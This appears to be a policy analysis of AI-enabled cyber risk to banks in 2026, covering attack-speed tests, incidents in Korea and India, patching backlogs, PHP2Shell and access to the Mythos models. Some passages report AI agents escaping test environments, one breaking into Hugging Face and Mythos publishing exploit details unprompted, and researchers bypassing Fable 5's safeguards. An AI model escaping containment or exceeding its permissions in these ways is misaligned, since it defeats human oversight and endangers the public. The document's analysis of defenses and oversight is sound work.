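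AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that held for Mythos, an equally capable model would have been free to download between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match Mythos's unusually large jump. In the autumn, the ECB found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler tests within four months, but that only the most advanced models could pass harder ones, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks*.

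The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), which represent Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, had already warned of this pace. In a joint statement on June 22, they said that AI would fundamentally change cyberattack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The statement contains no data, but it deserves attention mainly because the agencies see evidence of attacks that they can't publish, and because six officials from five governments rarely agree on wording this blunt. The progress of open-weight models in the following months fits the warning fairly well.

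The second buffer is banks' custom-built software. AISI's ranges imitate ordinary company networks, and there seems to be no public test of how well AI attacks custom-built bank software. Adrian and colleagues' view that AI works less well there is plausible, since a model has seen little such code.

### What the tests leave out

AISI says that its ranges are easier than real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also made sure that a route to full takeover exists. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it is inside, but can't say for sure whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones. In July, the Bank of England similarly concluded that the tests do not yet show that the leading models can reliably break into well-defended targets,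 according to a summary of its report by the trade body UK Finance (2026).

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of detecting and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, independently of the others. The intruder then has about a 52 percent chance of getting through. If the bank's chance at each step is 10 percent instead, the intruder's chance falls to 0.9^32, or about 3 percent. A fairly modest improvement in detection can therefore turn a likely takeover into an unlikely one, and AISI's range does not account for this.

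This is a strong reason for a single bank not to panic, but it is less reassuring for the financial system as a whole. If one attacker tries forty banks, each with the better detection, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is still about 75 percent.

In July, the OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment broke into Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team. This suggests that AI can break into real networks as well as test ones, but one case doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed, particularly against banks.

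Another objection is that many breaches don't require a software flaw. Intruders often log in with valid passwords, and a thief may only have to change a record that a bank's staff trust. The time to exploit a flaw is irrelevant to such attacks, and a bank that patched everything within an hour would still be open to them. This weakens the case for treating the discovery of flaws as the central part of the problem. It doesn't show that AI matters less, because AI can speed up these intrusions just as well.

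### Attacks on financial institutions in 2026

Authorities have linked AI to break-ins that exposed customers' data in South Korea and to thefts of money in India. As of early December 2026, however, no authority appears to have confirmed that an AI-enabled attack stopped a financial institution from making payments, taking deposits or trading.

The Korean attacks came to light on September 30. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The number of affected institutions was seven a week later and 16 by October 14, with about 100,000 personal records exposed, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89,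 according to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

Korean officials suspect that AI agents were involved, but as of October the police had not identified the attacker. The best evidence for AI's role is CrowdStrike's finding, reported in Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), that the attacker used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and xAI with an automated security-testing tool. None of these models was among the restricted ones the IMF had in mind in May, so keeping Mythos away from criminals did not protect the Korean banks.

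The attacker also didn't need to defeat the banks' core systems. *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) describes the entry points as side doors and the apparent failures as ordinary lapses in cyber hygiene. Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms reviewed by October 8. This supports the sceptics, since better routine upkeep might have stopped much of the hacking. But if nearly a quarter of the firms in a rich and closely supervised financial sector have such gaps, the finding that AI can break into weakly defended networks applies to many real institutions.

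In November, India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, said that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorized payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that handle payments for the government. The attackers altered business records and approvals so that legitimate payment systems would send the money, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). In one campaign, AI tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. CERT-In didn't say how much money was lost, but another Indian agency put the unauthorized transactions at tens of millions of rupees.

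CERT-In has not published its evidence for AI's part in these attacks, so outsiders cannot check its comparison between days and hours. If CERT-In is right, the Indian campaign is the best real-world sign that attacks have sped up, but the speedup came after the break-in, a stage that time to exploit doesn't measure.

The Korean case comes closest to what the IMF fears, because one attacker may have broken into many institutions within weeks. But it did not threaten financial stability, since the banks kept serving their customers. The Indian thieves needed the payment systems to keep working.

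## How fast can financial institutions repair the weaknesses AI finds?

Financial institutions have usually needed weeks to repair a software weakness, and no public data show that they became much faster in 2026. AI speeds up part of the work, but a bank still has to wait for its supplier's patch and for a time when it can safely take the system offline.

### Why the backlog grows

Running more copies of an AI model speeds up the search for flaws, and a failed search harms nobody. Repairs are riskier because they change systems that customers are using. Two patches that work separately can conflict, and if a bank installs a hundred at once and its payments stop, it may not know which patch caused the failure.

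Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank can repair 100 flaws a week and normally learns of 90, so it keeps up. Then AI triples discovery to 270 a week for three months, and the backlog grows by 170 a week to about 2,200. If discovery then falls to 50 a week because the bank has worked through its old code, clearing the backlog takes another 44 weeks. If temporary workers increase staff and repairs by a third from the start of the surge, the backlog peaks at about 1,800 and takes 21 weeks to clear. A one-third increase in staff can therefore cut the clearing time by more than half.

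When the discovery of new flaws will slow down is uncertain. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects discoveries to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026). The peak may not have come yet. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026). Microsoft bundles its fixes, so banks don't have eight times as many updates to install, but each bundle now changes much more code that a bank's old software may depend on.

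### The steps of a repair

When the bank in the earlier example learns of the flaw in its file program, it first needs a list of every machine that runs the program, including those where it is built into another company's product. AI can compare purchase records, network traffic and lists of installed software within hours, but it can't find a server that appears in none of them.

The bank then waits for the patch. AI may help the supplier write it sooner, but if the software is closed-source, the bank can do little except press the supplier.

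Once the patch arrives, staff install it on a test system and run a typical day's payments through it. AI can write tests and compare the results with the old version's. Old systems are hard to test because a bank can check only the connections it knows about. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that AI finds a flaw in seconds but "may not know what else breaks when you fix it".

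Someone accountable for the payment system has to approve the change. AI can save the approver reading time by summarizing the test results and the risks, but if hundreds of summaries arrive every week, the approver may stop checking them properly.

Most banks install such changes in a maintenance window, a period at night or on a weekend when they can take the system down, and AI doesn't make that window come sooner. The Institute of International Finance, a trade group for banks and other financial firms, argues for patching outside the usual windows if necessary, Crisanto and colleagues report. It wants people to see planned downtime as a sign of responsible security instead of an operational failure. Banks may also be able to avoid the wait through hot patching, which changes a program without interrupting its service. British regulators encourage it where feasible, according to Financial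 News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026). A decades-old ledger program is unlikely to allow it, however.

Installing the fix may take only minutes. Staff then check that the flaw is gone and that payments still work. If something fails, they roll back to the earlier version, which brings back the flaw. Rolling back gets harder once the new version has changed how it stores data and customers have made new payments.

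Here is how the time might add up, counting from the day the patch comes out. All the figures are invented:

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 2 | 0.5 | Machines missing from the records |
| Testing | 7 | 2.5 | Old systems with unknown connections |
| Approval | 3 | 1 | A person has to weigh the risk |
| Wait for a maintenance window | 6 | 6 | Customers need the service |
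| Installation, checks and possible rollback | 2 | 2 | Problems may appear only under real use |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | |

If AI speeds up a share p of the repair time by a factor of s, the whole repair becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. Here AI speeds up 60 percent of the work threefold, so the repair becomes about 1.7 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the repair would be only 2.5 times faster, because 8 of the 20 days would remain. Letting staff take the system down the next night would save another five days without any AI.

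### Four thousand people at Bank of America

Bank of America appears to be the only large bank that has said publicly how many people this work takes. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on October 14 that the bank had brought in 1,000 outside contractors to help fix flaws that Mythos and other AI models had exposed. They joined 3,000 of the bank's own staff, according to Kobie's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (2026). The contractors arrived in the second quarter of the year and are not included in the bank's permanent headcount because they were engaged as consultants, according to Faridi's *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (2026).

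Bank of America recruited 1,000 contractors to fix vulnerabilities found by Mythos, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026). Brian Moynihan said he had sought outside help because he worried that the bank could not work through all of Mythos's findings quickly enough. The contractors were still there in October, but he expects the bank to manage without them in the long run and the cost to fall.

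The cost of the software repairs alone is unclear. Kobie reports that the bank spent hundreds of millions of dollars in the quarter on fixing software and on its controls against money laundering. CBINEWS, citing the bank's earnings call, puts the total at "more than $200 million" and notes that Moynihan did not say how much went to each. The money-laundering problem was serious, and that same week the bank's $1.21 billion settlement with the US Treasury's financial crime unit and a $750 million fine from its banking regulator became public.

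If the contractors charged $150 an hour, which is a guess, 1,000 of them working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks would cost about $78 million. The bank would have paid its 3,000 employees anyway, so patching could explain a large part of the $200 million, but probably not all of it.

Many outlets repeated the story, including PYMNTS in *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026), but they all rely on what Moynihan said that day, so the repetition doesn't make the numbers more certain. The numbers also don't show how many flaws the bank fixed or how long each repair took. They are still informative because a bank with 3,000 people already doing this work decided within about twelve weeks of the Mythos announcement that it needed many more.

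Other banks have complained about costs without giving comparable figures. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, compared paying AI companies for protection from AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026).

### Measured repairs and expected ones

The September 2026 paper by Crisanto and colleagues at the BIS's Financial Stability Institute collects most of what authorities know about repair. Its best measurement comes from the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that in 2025 organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines as critical, down from 38 percent in 2024.

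The figure covers organizations of all kinds, not just banks, and it predates Mythos. It measures the share of flaws repaired, not how long repairs took. If the number of critical flaws rose by more than 46 percent from 2024 to 2025, organizations repaired a larger number of them in 2025 even though the share fell.

Verizon also found that software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 percent of breaches, compared with 13 percent for stolen passwords and other credentials. This weakens the argument that patching matters little because most intruders log in with stolen credentials.

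Crisanto and colleagues report that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, reviewed several firms and concluded that the discovery of vulnerabilities is accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond. The FCA can see inside these firms, so its view deserves considerable weight. But the finding shows only that the gap is widening, not how large it is.

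The phrase "from weeks to days" comes from voluntary guidance on frontier AI published in June by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a British group of financial firms and authorities. CMORG expects that firms will have to cut repair times from weeks to days and, in some cases, hours. This expectation is not evidence that firms already patch within hours.

When a Bank of England and FCA survey asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention, 64 percent of respondents named vulnerability management and patching, Financial News reports. That attention may bring money and quicker approvals, but the survey did not measure whether it has.

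### When the repair causes the outage

In an April bulletin, the Canadian supervisor OSFI advised institutions to patch faster and more often, but also warned that frequent patching and system updates can make outages more likely. Banks can patch faster without raising that risk only if they also test faster, so OSFI recommends simpler procedures for testing and approving changes.

In mid-November, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week. Microsoft's email service, Apple's payment service, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US air traffic system also failed within a few days. Administration officials said the outages were unconnected, although together they looked like an attack. The secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, said he was "98 percent" certain that they were not a coordinated attack, according to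 Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026).

Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed bank outages on rushed patches for flaws that AI had found, Stanciuc reports. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the outages to botched patches. The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated two of the account's claims unproven and one misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), partly because JPMorgan's official explanation contradicted the account.

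Six days later, Moynihan said that real-time AI cybersecurity patching was causing the recent glitches in banking, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026). This is better evidence than the unnamed sources, since he was speaking on the record about his own industry. But his explanation also flatters banks, because customers will forgive them more readily for hurrying to protect them than for carelessness. Hurried patching probably contributed to some of the outages, but there is no good public evidence on how many.

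This is consistent with the account of the officials who saw no connection, because banks under the same pressure to patch can make separate mistakes in the same week.

Whether a bank should test a patch before installing it depends on the flaw. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a week of testing lowers the chance of a failed installation from 5 percent to 1 percent, and a failure costs $5 million. Testing then saves $200,000 on average. If a breach would cost $100 million and its chance is 0.1 percent a day, a week's delay costs $700,000 on average, and the bank should install the patch at once. If the chance is 0.01 percent a day, the delay costs $70,000, and the bank should test first. In practice, the chance of a breach is the number a bank knows least about.

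Rushing to install patches is riskier for the financial system than for a single bank. If forty banks install the same faulty patch on the same night, their systems can all go down at once, causing the correlated failure the IMF fears even without an attacker. Each bank can reduce this danger by patching a few machines first and watching them for a day, but its other machines then stay exposed for a day longer.

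### The update warnings of October 2026

On October 22, central banks were monitoring a global cyber threat while security agencies told organizations to update their systems immediately or take them offline (Morina, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, 2026). The threat was almost certainly PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites and customer portals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had just given the same advice about PHP (Heaton, *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*, 2026).

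The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. *Neun Tage Blindflug* (2026), an IT Finanzmagazin article by managers at the German firms PPI and Cysmo, reports that researchers found them with the help of AI. Technical details leaked before the planned announcement, so PHP's developers released the patches early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
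| October 21 | PHP's developers release emergency patches |
| October 23 | They warn of another flaw, which the patches do not fix |
| October 26 | CISA adds the original two flaws to its list of those that attackers are exploiting |
| October 29 | Cysmo scans the public servers of 100 banks and insurers |

Several security companies besides Amazon detected exploitation attempts before the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Even a bank that installed the patch within a minute of its release would have done so four days after the first known attempt.

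Many institutions were slower because they first had to find out where they used PHP. Their inventories were often incomplete, especially for minor systems at the edge of the network. Cysmo scanned the 50 largest banks and 50 largest insurers in the German market and found more than 12,000 publicly reachable servers. One institution had 10 systems and another more than 2,500. PPI and Cysmo have a commercial interest in the subject, but this range makes it plausible that some security teams lost days on the inventory.

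The usual measures of how urgently to patch a flaw also disagreed. The flaws' severity score of 9.2 out of 10 put them at the top of most lists. But a widely used forecast of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days was only 5 to 12 percent in the first days, when attacks were already under way. It jumped to 99.98 percent around October 26. A bank that waited for the forecast to rise or for CISA to confirm the attacks (Ahmed, 2026, *CISA Confirms PHP2Shell Exploitation, Orders Federal Agencies to Patch*) would have lost five days after the patch was available.

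Financial institutions seem to have avoided serious damage. Constantin's *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (2026) reports that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Banks in Japan went offline, apparently as a precaution. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that there was no wave of successful attacks even after CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws.

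Some of this was luck. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected, and only servers with certain PHP versions and settings were vulnerable. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, attackers could have done much more damage in the same four-day gap. In October, British firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA than in all but one month of the past five years, but nobody has shown that PHP2Shell was the reason.

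### When the patch has to wait

If a bank can't patch a flaw in time, it can make the flaw harder to reach. OSFI recommends doing this with network segmentation and access restrictions. Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can connect only to the machines it needs. For example, 3,000 office computers might be able to connect to a ledger server that only needs to exchange data with five payment servers. If the bank blocks those computers, an intruder on a clerk's laptop can no longer directly reach a flaw in the ledger server. Segmentation also limits the damage one breach can cause, because an intruder who gets into the ledger server can't easily move from there to other machines.

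Access limits include removing unneeded accounts, requiring a second proof of identity, and turning off the feature that contains the flaw. Turning off a feature helped with the additional PHP flaw of October 23, which did not get an emergency patch, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*. According to Heaton, PHP's developers planned to fix the flaw in their next routine release and meanwhile recommended turning off a setting that tracks the progress of file uploads. Few customers would miss this feature. Taking a whole system offline is the most thorough option, but it stops the service, as an attack might have.

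Extra monitoring gives the bank a better chance of catching someone who exploits the flaw, but it leaves the flaw open. Monitoring is also worth continuing after the patch. Amazon advised PHP users to look for signs of intrusion from October 17 onward, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

AI could speed up this work by studying network traffic and proposing which connections to block. But a month of traffic can miss a payment file that goes out only once a quarter, and blocking that connection could stop the payment, so stopgaps also need some testing. Segmenting an old network can take months, so a bank has to do most of it in advance.

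The evidence that such measures work against attackers who use AI is mostly indirect. Crisanto and colleagues describe an intruder who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, taking more than 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit Security, a company that investigated the break-ins, judged that standard controls such as patching, changing passwords and segmentation could have dealt with many of the flaws involved. That judgment is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and nobody has measured how much segmentation would have slowed the intruder.

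### Repair times against attack times

No authority appears to publish how long banks take to repair a flaw, so a direct comparison with the speed of attack isn't possible. The nearest figures measure different things:

| Side | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Median of 4 hours from disclosure to first use, for flaws of 2024 | Counts only flaws that attackers exploited, and probably exaggerates the trend |
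| Attack | PHP2Shell attempt 4 days before the patch | One observed case |
| Repair | 26% of critical flaws fully repaired in 2025 | Measured, for organizations of all kinds |
| Repair | Weeks, shrinking to days or hours | CMORG's expectation |

Attackers clearly exploit the flaws they choose faster than a bank that needs weeks can repair them, but those flaws are a small minority. In ExploitGym, a test that Crisanto and colleagues cite, Mythos turned 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities (17 percent) into working exploits, and GPT-5.5 did so for 13 percent. Newer models would probably do better. Still, a bank that can tell which flaws are urgent doesn't need to repair everything within hours, but the misleading forecast for PHP2Shell shows how hard it can be to identify the urgent ones.

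The earlier example of forty banks gives an idea of what faster repair would achieve. The exploit again appears two days after the patch, and the average repair takes 20 days, 12 days with AI, or 7 days with AI and urgent downtime:

| Average repair time | Banks still open on day 2 | Total exposure from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 36 | 724 bank-days |
| 12 days | 34 | 406 bank-days |
| 7 days | 30 | 210 bank-days |

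Cutting the average repair time from 20 days to 7 reduces total exposure by about 70 percent. That would protect many banks if the attacker needs time to work through them. It helps much less if the attacker can strike all forty banks at once, because thirty are still vulnerable when the exploit appears. Against such an attacker, a bank would need to finish the repair within a day or two, or already have a stopgap in place.

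## What do institutions need before AI improves their defenses, and who has it?

A bank needs good records of its own systems, clear limits on what an AI tool may change, and people with the authority to overrule the tool. The bank also needs access to a capable model. Large American banks got the strongest models first in 2026, while many banks elsewhere waited for months or used a rival model.

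### What the IMF's conditions mean in a bank

The IMF said the benefits of defensive AI depend on investment in integration, governance and human oversight, but did not describe what these would look like in practice.

Integration means the tool can read the bank's records and act on its systems. It often fails for mundane reasons. For example, two systems may list the same clerk under different usernames, or a supplier may delete its logs after a week. The bank's inventory may list a server by its serial number without noting that it processes salary payments.

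Missing logs can matter more than the quality of the model. If 30 percent of a bank's machines send no logs and attacks are spread evenly across all machines, a detector that catches 99 percent of the attacks that appear in its logs will catch about 69 percent of all attacks. A perfect detector would raise this to 70 percent, while collecting logs from the remaining machines would raise it to 99 percent.

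Governance means written rules on what the tool may read and change. A bank might let it isolate an ordinary laptop but not a payment server, and prevent it from changing its own permissions or deleting the record of its actions. Someone also has to test new versions of the model. Anthropic made Mythos better at attacks within weeks without announcing a new model, and an unannounced change to a bank's tool could also alter which alerts it closes.

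Human oversight means that named people are responsible for the tool. An executive might be accountable for its mistakes, while someone on each shift has the authority to disconnect or reconnect a payment server. If that person has to phone two managers first, an attack at night could go unanswered until both pick up. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) says that banks will need more agile decision-making to benefit from faster tools, and that the technical quality of the resulting repairs is uncertain.

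### When to cut off a payment server

Adrian and colleagues want both defense at machine speed and strong human oversight, but these conflict whenever a person takes longer to approve a response than the intruder takes to make the next move.

Suppose an AI tool suspects that an intruder is on the server that sends a bank's payments. The bank could have set the tool up in one of these ways:

- **Approval first:** The tool recommends cutting the server off, and an officer decides after about twenty minutes.
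- **Automatic within limits:** The tool immediately blocks the server's connections to the office network but keeps its payment connections open. The officer decides on the rest.
- **Review afterwards:** The tool cuts off the whole server at once, and people check later whether it was right.

To compare them, suppose that 16 percent of these alarms are real, as after triage in the earlier example. A mistaken full cutoff stops payments for a few hours and costs $3 million. An intruder who gets from the server to other machines does an extra $20 million in damage. A slow intruder has a 30 percent chance of doing so during the twenty minutes, and a fast one 90 percent. The limited cutoff costs $100,000 when it is mistaken and stops four out of five intruders who would otherwise reach other machines. All of these figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the officer always decides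 correctly.

| Arrangement | Average cost per alarm, slow intruder | Average cost per alarm, fast intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | $960,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Automatic within limits | $276,000 | $660,000 |
| Review afterwards | $2,520,000 | $2,520,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of stopping payments when the alarm is real, because the bank would have to stop them anyway.

Against a slow intruder, waiting for approval costs much less than cutting off the server at every alarm. Against a fast one it costs more, which is the best argument for the IMF's call for machine speed. In general, an immediate full cutoff is cheaper than waiting if

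p > W / (W + qL)

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, W is the cost of a mistaken cutoff, q is the chance that the intruder escapes during the wait, and L is the damage if that happens. With the numbers above, the alarm needs at least a 33 percent chance of being real if intruders are slow, but only 14 percent if they are fast.

A bank can also lower W, the cost of a mistaken cutoff, by preparing a fallback. This can make automatic action safer even if the AI doesn't improve. If a spare server could take over payments within minutes, a mistaken cutoff might cost $300,000 instead of $3 million, and the threshold for slow intruders would fall from 33 percent to about 5 percent.

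The limited cutoff looks best here largely because of the assumption that it prevents most escapes. It would do little against a thief already sending false payments, because the payment connections stay open. In that case, the bank would do better to let the tool hold unusual payments.

For approval to protect a bank, the officer must also think about each recommendation. Accepting every one within seconds only adds delay. A bank could test for this by occasionally including a wrong recommendation in a drill.

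### Risks that come with the tool

A defensive AI tool gives attackers something new to attack. It needs permissions across the network to isolate machines, so an intruder who takes it over may not have to break into the other machines one by one. Strict limits help here too, because an intruder who hijacks a tool that can isolate only laptops can't use it to isolate anything else.

An AI tool can also do damage without an attacker. Adrian and colleagues cite a warning by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that badly governed AI can undermine stability even when nobody intends harm. They also describe a controlled test in which Mythos escaped from its isolated environment, emailed a researcher and, without being told to, published exploit details on public websites. A bank would presumably give its tool less freedom than the testers gave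 Mythos. Still, the case is a good reason to enforce limits through network permissions as well as instructions, because permissions don't depend on the model's compliance.

The risk to the whole system comes from many banks using the same few providers. In the earlier example, each of forty banks had its own flaw and a 5 percent chance of a breach in a year. Suppose an AI tool from a common provider cuts that chance to 2 percent, but there is also a 1 percent chance each year that an attacker compromises the provider and gets into all forty banks through it.

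| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank is breached | 5% | 3% |
| Expected breaches | 2 | 1.2 |
| Chance that ten or more banks are breached | about 1 in 48,000 | about 1 in 100 |

Each bank is safer with the tool and has good reason to buy it, yet a mass breach becomes far more likely.

The result changes if the forty banks already share a flaw that has a 5 percent chance of exposing them all. If the tool cuts that chance to 2 percent but adds the same 1 percent risk from the provider, the chance of a mass breach falls to about 3 percent. So defensive AI is most likely to help the system where banks already share weaknesses. The IMF thinks they share many. If it is right, the protection is probably worth the added risk, provided the tools are well secured.

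### Who got access first

Large American banks besides JPMorgan Chase got early access to Mythos. By mid-May they were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, according to a Reuters report cited by Insurance Journal (2026). The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs was also testing the model.

British banks waited longer for Mythos than Anthropic had led them to expect. On April 16, the company said it would release Mythos to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). British and Japanese institutions were still waiting on June 2, according to Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026).

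Euro area officials differed mainly in what they stressed about banks' lack of access to Mythos. Germany's central bank president, Joachim Nagel, said that all institutions should be able to use it, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse, Retail Banker International reports. According to Insurance Journal, Frank Elderson, vice chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, agreed that the lack of access made matters worse for euro area banks but told them it was "not an excuse for inaction".

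India's central bank discussed the risks with foreign regulators and domestic lenders. The National Payments Corporation of India tried to get early access together with a few banks, Retail Banker International reports. The joint request was sensible because a flaw in a shared payment system can affect every bank that uses it.

OpenAI filled part of the gap. It began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7, the day of the IMF's post (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Later that month, Japan's finance minister said the country's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, would get the model, according to The Next Web (2026). In Britain, Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide gained access, and NatWest and Santander were already using it, according to Rolfe's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity AI Access to Major UK Banks*.

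Anthropic's June expansion brought its program to about 200 organizations. One of the new users was Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades for financial institutions, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, so the program covers at most about one in a thousand of them.

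### The export order of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

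The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own older Opus 4.8, could also identify those vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order withheld very little that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere.

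Some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). On June 26, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, less than three weeks after imposing them.

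Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of American organizations. Information Age reports that Australian agencies still didn't have Mythos 5 after the controls ended. ENISA had it by September 10, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Defenders outside the United States could therefore remain without access long after the legal restrictions end.

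The episode also tested in practice what happens when a bank depends on one provider. A bank that had kept its older tools and its analysts would have lost only the extra protection. In the forty-bank example, returning from a 2 percent yearly breach risk to 5 percent for nineteen days adds about 0.06 expected breaches across all the banks. The risk would have been much greater for a bank that had replaced its analysts with the model.

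Using a second American provider would not have fully solved the problem. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Even if two providers' technical failures are unrelated, a government order can cut off both companies' foreign customers on the same day. Banco de España had argued in the spring that Europe should develop its own strong capabilities.

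### Does restricting access help defenders?

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use a similar model. In early June, Anthropic said it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Banks without access can also benefit from the extra time, for example by installing a patch after a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in an operating system.

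But the partners don't search a small bank's own ledger program. If the bank can't search it either, it may have no head start when attackers get a similar model. Banco de España wanted firms outside the United States to have access to Glasswing or something like it because an unfixed weakness in one part of a connected system can harm the rest.

Safeguards on public models can also hinder defenders. A request to search for vulnerabilities looks much the same from a bank as from a thief, so Fable 5's filters block ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. The filter Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so an unvetted bank may get a weaker model when it checks its own code.

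Lacking access to Mythos probably hurt banks less in 2026 than the dispute suggests. The attacker in South Korea used unrestricted models, and the apparent failures there were ordinary lapses that a bank could have found without Mythos. Elderson was right that banks had plenty to do in the meantime. Nagel's case for wider access still gets stronger with time, because attackers' alternatives improve while excluded defenders wait. A short restriction is defensible if developers use it to give more defenders access quickly, but a long one mostly protects those who got access first.

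Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's global affairs work, defended vetted access at the IMF's annual meetings in October. According to Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026), he said defenders still had an advantage because users must pass identity checks to get some advanced abilities, and he urged governments, technology companies and banks to prepare over the next twelve months. That period ends in October 2027, but Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so banks should probably plan for less time than Sellitto suggested.

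### Wider access after June

Anthropic has since made access broader and cheaper. In August, it let customers of its enterprise service scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Anthropic states that vetted teams using Mythos 5.2 directly pay $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 5 million would have cost $3,125 with Mythos Preview and costs $1,000 with Mythos 5.2.

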